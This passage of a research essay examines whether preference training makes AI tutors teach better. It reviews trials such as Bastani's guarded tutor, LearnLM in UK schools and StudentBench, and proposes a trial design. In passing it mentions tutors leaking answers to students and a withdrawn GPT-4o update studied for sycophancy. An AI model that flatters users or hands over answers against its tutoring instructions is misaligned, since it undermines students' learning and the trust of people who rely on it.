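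It isn't clear whether OpenAI has done so. Its current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says the mode is available for all ChatGPT models, which would be consistent with a set of instructions added to any of them. But OpenAI could also have trained those models to teach, and the page doesn't explain how the mode works internally. It warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. Some schools can require the mode and parents can schedule it, but most students can turn it off by deleting a word from the message box, so their willingness to keep using it matters more than how persistently it tutors.

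Google describes LearnLM as a set of capabilities "fine-tuned for learning" that are now part of Gemini. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* reports that LearnLM powers Guided Learning. The published LearnLM method used preference data about teaching, so Guided Learning has a documented link to such data.

Instructions probably matter in Guided Learning too. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) shows ordinary Gemini and Guided Learning answering the same physics problem. Ordinary Gemini presents the information all at once, while Guided Learning starts to break the problem into steps. If the same trained model wrote both replies, the difference must come from something the mode adds. That would fit LearnLM's design, which ties teaching to instructions.

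The Decoder reports that Anthropic's learning mode also asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. Perczel and colleagues, who developed TeachLM, classify all three companies' modes as prompt-engineered.

| Mode | System instructions | Training for teaching |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study mode | Yes, at launch | Planned in 2025, not confirmed since |
| Google's Guided Learning | Yes, according to Perczel and colleagues | Yes, through LearnLM |
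| Anthropic's learning mode | Yes, according to Perczel and colleagues | None mentioned by Perczel and colleagues |

Perczel and colleagues also held dozens of conversations with the three modes in 2025. They found that the modes often missed what a student already knew, relied on multiple-choice questions and gave away answers. They blamed these problems on the limits of prompting. But the test was informal, and one of the modes, Guided Learning, used training as well as prompting. The companies didn't offer the modes through a programming interface, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test on a large scale.

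OpenAI's decision to start with instructions is weak evidence about whether preference data can teach a model to tutor, because the company said it did this for speed and still intended to train the behaviour later. A model also has to be trained to follow instructions, and preference data helped InstructGPT do that. Study mode may therefore rely on preference comparisons that had nothing to do with teaching. Google's decision shows that a large developer thought teaching data was worth adding, but a good lesson from Guided Learning could be due more to the mode's instructions than to that data.

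### Why logs can't identify the cause

Developers don't publish the preference data behind deployed models, so nobody can trace a logged reply to the comparisons that encouraged it. GPT-4o-mini may have solved the Massachusetts students' assignments because raters had favoured full solutions, because it had imitated example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or because its pretraining text contained many programming questions followed by working code. It had also been instructed to be helpful, and the students had asked for code. Any of these causes could have produced the same log. Developers rarely reveal that they have changed a feedback signal. The developer of the withdrawn GPT-4o update did, but it had made other changes at the same time.

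Features outside the trained model can affect a tutor's behaviour more than the training an observer wants to study. When Zhao, Knežević and Käser had Qwen2.5-32B reason about its teaching before each reply, leakage to their most persistent simulated student fell from 70% to 3%. Having a second model check and rewrite replies lowered it to 4%. Neither change required new training, but a student who used the tutor with and without one of them might well conclude that only one version had learned to teach.

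Open models allow a better test, because some developers release versions saved before and after preference training. Yao and colleagues used such versions to study sycophancy. The Massachusetts conversations are public, so researchers could give each version the same student messages and system instruction, and measure how often it solved, explained or hinted. If the share of full solutions jumped after the preference stage, that stage would be responsible, and the researchers could then search the data used in that stage for the cause. But they could compare only one reply at a time, since the students' later messages responded to what GPT-4o-mini had written.

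## Trials with students: whether preferred tutors produce learning

To find out whether students learn more from the tutors people prefer, researchers need a test that students take without help, and few have given one. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning in people, and only one measured transfer or what students remembered later. Research on human teaching, which goes back further, gives some reason to doubt that students can tell how much they have learned.

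### Feeling of learning

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 physics students at Harvard one topic by lecture and another through group work. Half had the lecture for the first topic and half for the second. In the lecture, the instructor worked through sample problems while students listened. In the group-work class, students tried the same problems together before the instructor explained them. After each class, students took a short test and rated how much they felt they had learned.

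Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test after the active class, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. A gain of that size would move an average student past about 69% of the group. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of group work as a sign that they weren't learning, while the smooth lecture made them feel they understood. Working from a hint similarly takes more effort than reading a full solution, which can leave a student feeling that they understand. If these students had chosen between the two classes right afterwards, many would probably have preferred the lecture, even though they learned less from it.

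The evidence from course evaluations is less clear. Many studies compare sections of one course, in which different teachers prepare students for a common exam. *Student Ratings of Teaching* (Benton and Cashin, 2012) reviewed the older research and concluded that ratings are generally valid, but advised universities not to rely on them alone. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed the studies that compared sections and found no significant correlation between ratings and learning. Small studies had reported sizeable correlations and large ones little or none, which suggested that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Ratings may still be useful, since a common exam captures only part of what a teacher does and sections of one course may differ little in how much students learn.

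An exam at the end of a course can also be a misleading proxy for learning. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in the current course tended to get better evaluations, but their students did worse in later, more advanced courses.

### An unrestricted assistant and a guarded tutor

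*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised with an unrestricted assistant, a guarded tutor or no AI, then took an exam on their own. The guarded tutor's prompt included hints designed by teachers and an instruction not to give the answer.

According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the unrestricted assistant raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well on the exam as those without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading the guarded tutor's result as a learning gain, because the safeguards only offset the harm.

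Practice scores ranked the two tutors correctly but wrongly ranked both above no AI. Students' opinions were no more reliable. Those who had used the unrestricted assistant didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A developer who collected preferences from these students would probably not have detected the harm.

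The trial provides little evidence about preference training itself, because both tutors used the same trained model. It does show that instructions alone can change what students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026) calculate in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than those with the unrestricted one. Withholding answers may not explain all of that difference, because the guarded tutor's prompt also contained the correct solutions, which protected students from some of GPT-4's mistakes.

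Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards using the same AI tool in different ways. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, a scaffolded tutor taught students no more than ChatGPT did. In the other, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. A tutor can therefore behave as its designers intended without improving learning.

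### Ratings and test scores in other trials

Four other studies recorded both what students learned and what they thought of the experience. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in an active class. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 study of active classes. The tutor followed a structured lesson plan and had step-by-step solutions in its prompt.

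Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool and half could use none. Both groups took a test straight afterwards and another a week later, without help either time.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, with 55 classes and 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and maths courses. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including Socratic coaches, practice tutors and simulated business partners. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use their tools immediately and which would wait a term. They compared each class's results with those from earlier terms, using only supervised exams where students had no access to AI.

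*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training to be tutors. In some lessons, they could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on how they would respond to a pupil.

| Study | What differed between groups | Result on tests without AI | What learners reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | AI lesson or active class | Larger gains with the AI lesson | More engagement and motivation with AI |
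| Contractor and Reyes | AI allowed or forbidden | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD a week later | 11% higher enjoyment with AI |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | Instructors' AI tools now or later | +0.32 SD by student, +0.26 SD by class | No detectable change in course ratings |
| Thomas and colleagues | AI feedback available or not | Significant gains in two of seven lessons | Most who rated the feedback found it helpful |

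Learners' opinions matched their test results in the first two studies but not in the other two. In the university trial, the estimated change in course ratings was −0.11 SD, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.10. The ratings may have risen slightly, but a university relying on them would have had no reason to think its students had learned more. Yet in a survey that only 41% of students in the classes with AI answered, respondents were 16 times as likely to say that the tools had improved their education as to say the opposite. The instructors also knew which of their classes had AI, which could have affected their teaching or, where they marked the exams themselves, their grading.

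In the study of trainee tutors, trainees asked for feedback in about a third of the lessons that offered it, according to the counts in the published table, though the text implies two-thirds. Those who asked may have been keener to begin with, so a favourable rating from people who chose to use a tool is little evidence of its effect on everyone who was offered it. The gains in two lessons, of 0.28 and 0.33 SD, remained after Thomas and colleagues adjusted for how likely each trainee was to ask, which they estimated from the trainee's behaviour.

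Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score a week later. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain of 3.9. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0 on average. Experience with a tool may help people judge it, but individual students may still have misjudged their own gains even though the average estimate was close.

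None of these studies varied preference data. In Contractor and Reyes's study, most students in the AI group used standard ChatGPT and still learned more on average, which is evidence against the view that an ordinary helpful assistant prevents learning. Many used it to explain concepts. The few who had it do the writing got much better marks for the first essay, but lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without it. There were probably only about seven such students, so this is weak evidence about the danger of delegating work.

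Another trial, in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), compared an AI tutor called Medly with usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Medly users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group dropped out before the final test, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The complete product may be better than ordinary revision, but the trial doesn't show which part of it helped.

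### LearnLM in five UK schools

Google's LearnLM is the only tutor in these trials with published evidence of preference training for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team and Eedi, an online maths platform, tested a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 165 students aged 13 to 15.

When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 students a prewritten hint for that mistake. The other 74 chatted with a human tutor, and the platform randomly chose for each session whether the tutor wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM. In the supervised sessions, the tutor could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it. The student then tried the question again and, if necessary, a similar one. The first question in the next unit tested transfer.

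| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually right within the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next unit after help from LearnLM than after help from a human tutor, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The result is encouraging, but it is uncertain enough to need repeating. Students usually started the next unit soon after the help, so even this measure doesn't show what they remembered a month later. Because the same student could get both kinds of tutoring, the trial also couldn't measure the effect of using LearnLM for a whole term.

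The trial can't show whether LearnLM's preference training helped, because no group used the original Gemini model. LearnLM was instructed to ask Socratic questions, and its prompt included the student's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The original Gemini might have done as well with the same prompt and supervisors. The supervisors may also have improved the lessons. Several said they had learned new questions from LearnLM, which could have helped the students they taught without it.

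The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with edits of one or two characters. This measures whether a draft was good enough to send, which is a lower standard than being the best available reply. A busy tutor may also approve a message she wouldn't have written.

The edits are more informative, since each one pairs a rejected draft with a message the tutor preferred. About 44% of them changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor said "quite often the students just got frustrated". A model trained on these pairs would probably learn to stop asking sooner. It isn't clear whether students would then learn more, because the researchers didn't send a random sample of drafts unedited. Testing this would require a safe way to send students flawed but harmless drafts.

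### Expert preferences beside learning gains

A trial from September 2026 comes closer to comparing preferences with learning. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people spent an hour either preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, or watching unrelated videos. Those who prepared worked with one of 13 AI tutors or met a human tutor by video. All participants took one test beforehand and another with different questions afterwards, both without help.

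The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Their average gain was 0.6 points lower than the human tutors' (90% interval −2.2 to +1.0), which met the researchers' standard for equivalence. No group only practised GRE questions, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of lesson plans and practice problems that the AI systems had written for the same student. Northcutt and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, as RLHF does. The experts clearly preferred some systems to others, and Anthropic's Opus models scored near the top. But some systems with low expert scores produced learning gains comparable to those of human tutors.

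This is a warning for anyone who treats expert preferences as a measure of learning, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. They judged plans and problems, not the replies students read during the lesson. The learning results were also too noisy to rank the tutors well. The researchers' equivalence limit of 0.25 SD was 4.09 points, so the SD of learning gains was about 16.4 points. With roughly 170 sessions per tutor, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two tutors is about

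1.96 × 16.4 × √(2/170) ≈ 3.5 points.

Adjusting for earlier scores would reduce this somewhat. Even so, one tutor would have to beat another by about half the benefit of tutoring over videos before the difference was clear. Experts could have ranked the tutors correctly, and the trial might still have been unable to confirm it.

The experts' choices did track one other measure, the share of answers to maths practice problems that students disputed. This share was lower for systems whose problems the experts preferred. A disputed answer isn't always wrong, but the pattern suggests the experts noticed something students also cared about.

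Comparisons of finished text also don't measure how long students wait for a reply. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the maths sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages were associated with more correct practice, and more correct practice was associated with larger gains. None of these links was significant in the verbal sessions, and the researchers didn't randomise reply speed. Still, a reward model trained on text alone might give a higher score to a slightly better explanation from a system so slow that students lose interest.

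### What students say they want

Students often say they want the kind of help that teachers recommend. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 secondary school students in China about AI tutors for maths. When asked what a tutor should do if they were stuck, 65.6% chose giving hints and only 3.0% chose giving the correct answer. Writing in their own words, 54.9% said a tutor should never give the answer directly. About half wanted the tutor to start with small hints and gradually increase the help.

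The survey may overstate the demand for hints. Teachers had invited the students to take part, and the hint option, "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking", sounds more admirable than asking for an answer. Even a student who sincerely wanted to learn algebra when she filled in the survey could just want to finish her homework late at night. Following a hint takes effort immediately, while the benefit comes later, perhaps on a test.

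A student's choice in the moment can differ from her stated wish, and a developer can't determine from either which reply would teach her more. She sees only one version of the lesson, so she can't compare what she learned with what she would have learned from the other. Students' choices may still contain some information about learning. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Liu and colleagues in which people who asked an AI for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than people who asked for answers. But the hint-seekers may already have been better or more motivated students.

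Preferences also vary between students. In *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (2026), students who wanted a mixture of questions and answers tended to have more sophisticated beliefs about science than those who wanted direct answers. The differences were small and no longer significant under a stricter test. If the pattern is real, the students with most to gain from a different approach could push a reward model trained on all students' choices towards direct answers.

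Developers should still consider what students like, because a tutor can't teach someone who stops using it. Adak and colleagues describe a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which access alone didn't lead to much real tutoring. A slightly less effective tutor could produce more learning overall if many more students kept working with it. Developers could also let students choose in advance how much help they get, for example by setting the tutor to hold back full solutions until they have made three attempts. The wish they expressed in the survey would then have some influence on the help they get late at night.

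### A trial that would isolate preference data

To find out whether preference data can train a better tutor, researchers would need to change the data and nothing else. They could start with one base model and a large set of tutoring conversations, each with two candidate replies. One group of raters would choose the more helpful reply. Teachers would judge the same pairs, but choose the reply more likely to help the student solve a similar problem alone the following week. Any difference between the two datasets would then come from the judgements.

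The researchers should first check how often the two sets of labels disagree. If they differ on only 5% of pairs, the trained models may behave almost identically, and the researchers would learn little from a trial. If the labels differ enough, the researchers could train models on each set with the same method and settings. They would need several models per set, because a difference between just two models could be due to chance variation in training rather than the labels. Comparing these models with one that had no preference training would show whether either set of labels helped.

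All the models should be tested with the same two system instructions and work without human editing. In each group, half of the students could use a tutor with a plain instruction to be helpful, and half a tutor told to guide them towards the answer. Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that instructions can matter a great deal. If teachers' labels improve learning only under the plain instruction, a developer could get the same benefit more cheaply by writing a better prompt.

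The researchers would assign students at random within each class and keep them with the same tutor for several weeks. Neither students nor teachers would know which version a student had. Random assignment by session, as in the LearnLM trial, needs fewer students but makes delayed results hard to interpret, because a student's score a month later would reflect several tutors. The final analysis should count students in their assigned group even if they stopped using the tutor, since a tutor can fail by losing students.

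The main outcome would be an unaided test at least a week after the last session. It should include problems like the ones students had practised and, to measure transfer, problems of a new kind. Students would also rate each session. If the tutor trained on teachers' choices got lower ratings but better test scores, teachers' judgements would be a better guide to learning than students' ratings. If it gave more hints without improving scores, training would have taught it to reply as the teachers wanted, but their idea of a good reply would be in doubt.

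Such a trial would have to be large. Each group needs about 16/d² students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.18 SD, the gap between Bastani and colleagues' two tutors, requires about 490 students per group, and a difference of 0.1 SD requires 1,600. A pre-test that explained half the variation in final scores would halve these numbers, but the extra instruction groups and repeated training runs would raise them.

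The comparison might disadvantage some students, but the researchers could switch everyone to the better tutor after the delayed test. They could also have teachers compare replies from the recorded sessions without seeing the students' results, then check whether students who had received more of the preferred replies learned more. Those students would differ in other ways, so this check couldn't replace the randomized comparison, but it could help identify which judgements made the tutor teach worse, such as preferring another question when the student needed to see a worked step.
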